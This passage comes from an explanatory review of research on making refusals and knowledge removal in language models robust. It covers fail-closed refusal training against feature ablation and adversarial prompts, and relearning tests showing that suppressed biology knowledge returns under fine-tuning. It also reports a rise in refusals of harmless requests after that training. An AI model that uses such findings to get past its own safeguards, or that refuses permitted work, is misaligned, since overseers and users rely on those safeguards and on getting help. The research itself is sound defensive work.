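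It also describes only the model's output. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signs that a response is harmful become clearer as the response gets longer, but they are hard to detect except at certain marker tokens. A model may therefore still contain these signs after its predictions stop reflecting them.

How far into a response a model suppresses harmful content is separate from whether the network has redundant mechanisms for doing so. A model could use the same internal feature to suppress harmful content at all 100 positions, and disabling that feature would then stop the suppression everywhere.

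### Building several refusal mechanisms

Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models is fail-open, like an electric lock that opens when the power fails. They tried to train fail-closed models, which would keep refusing after losing part of the refusal mechanism.

In each of ten training rounds, they identified a feature the model used to refuse, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests with that feature and all the earlier ones switched off. The model could lower its error only by learning another way to refuse. On harmless requests, they left the features on and trained the model to stay close to its original behavior.

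They tested this on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using six kinds of adversarial prompt. The table gives averages over all five models.

| Measure | Original models | After fail-closed training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial prompts that produced harmful answers | 28.4% | 1.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, when they resembled harmful ones | 92.4% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy on six general tests | 63.4% | 62.9% |

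Four other defenses let through between 2.1 and 11.1 percent of the adversarial prompts. The gap between fail-closed training and the best of them was only 0.44 percentage points and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). So although fail-closed training clearly improved on the original models, it may be no better than the best existing defense. The weakest of the four, at 11.1 percent, was the kind of training that Qi and colleagues used to reach later tokens. Most of its failures came from one model, Gemma2-9B, which it hardly improved.

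A comparison within one model, Llama3-8B, gives better evidence of redundancy. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten features identified during training, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose only from 0 to 1 percent. In a control version, each round of training switched off only the newest feature, so the model could go on relying on older ones. Removing the control's ten features raised the share to 97 percent.

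The control version also illustrates the two senses of "sufficient". Adding any one of several of its features could make the model refuse harmless requests, so each was enough to produce some refusals. But these features did not act as independent backups when the others were missing.

Training had prepared the model for the loss of exactly those ten features, so this test is not a true worst case. A fresh search of the finished model could reveal other weak points, as with the image classifiers trained against a one-step attack. The last five features were also almost inactive on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that the model had by then begun to refuse in a way that their search for features could not detect.

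The original and retrained versions of Llama3-8B have the same architecture and nearly the same general accuracy. Both refuse almost all harmful requests that come without an adversarial disguise. The retraining added spare routes to a refusal. This made refusal harder to break, but it doesn't show that the model understands any better why a request is dangerous.

### Whether removed knowledge comes back

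Researchers can test more directly whether an intervention has destroyed an ability or only blocked it by training the model further and measuring how quickly the ability returns. The speed means little by itself, because it also depends on the learning rate, the quality of the training text and the difficulty of the subject. If an ability returns after 50 steps of training, the model may have kept it all along, or the subject may be so easy that any model could learn it in 50 steps.

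A model that never saw the material separates these explanations. Suppose the altered model needs S steps to reach a certain score, and a model that never learned the subject needs N steps of the same training. The share of the work that the altered model avoids is

1 − S/N

If S is 50 and N is 350, the share is 86 percent, so the altered model must have kept something useful. If N is also 50, the share is zero, and the quick return is no evidence of hidden knowledge.

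O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Deep Ignorance*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters that they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. For some models, they filtered related documents out of the training data. They trained another model on all the data, then suppressed its knowledge with a method that scrambles its internal activity on the subject.

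At first, filtering and suppression lowered scores on the biology questions by broadly similar amounts, and neither harmed general ability much. An experimenter who checked only whether the behavior had stopped would have seen little difference between them.

Further training revealed a large difference between the filtered models and the suppressed model. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after the main training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly restored the suppressed knowledge but did not change the filtered models' scores. This suggests the text did not supply the knowledge, so the suppressed model must have already contained it.

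In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a much smaller model, with 254 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia, could relearn what it had lost. They removed its knowledge of biology in several ways, then trained each version on a mix of biology and other articles. The table shows how long each version took to predict biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

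| How they removed biology | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppressed after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles left out of training | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology and related subjects left out | 350 | 92 million |
| Confined to chosen parts in training, then deleted | 350 | 92 million |

Leaving out chemistry, medicine and earth science as well as biology slowed the filtered models by only 25 more steps, so a lack of useful background outside biology probably explains little of the gap between 50 and 325 steps.

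In the last row, deleting a small part of the model did remove the knowledge. During training, Shilov and colleagues let articles labeled as biology change only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They then set those parts to zero. The deletion was small and selective, like many of the breaks in earlier sections, and the drop in performance alone could not have shown that the knowledge was gone. Relearning time showed it, because the model took as long to relearn biology as one that had hardly seen any.

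The comparison is imperfect because filters miss some documents, so the baseline models had probably learned a little of the subject. Slow recovery of the knowledge also doesn't prove that none remained, since a better training method might recover it sooner. And a model that lacks dangerous information can still use it when it appears in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models.

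The method is also harder to apply to refusals. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist harmful further training better than models that had seen it. They suggest that a tendency, such as willingness to comply with a harmful request, is easy to acquire because it takes little precise knowledge. If so, a model that had never seen harmful compliance might learn it within a few steps. If a safety-trained model started complying just as quickly, we could not tell from the number of steps whether it had the tendency all along or learned it anew.
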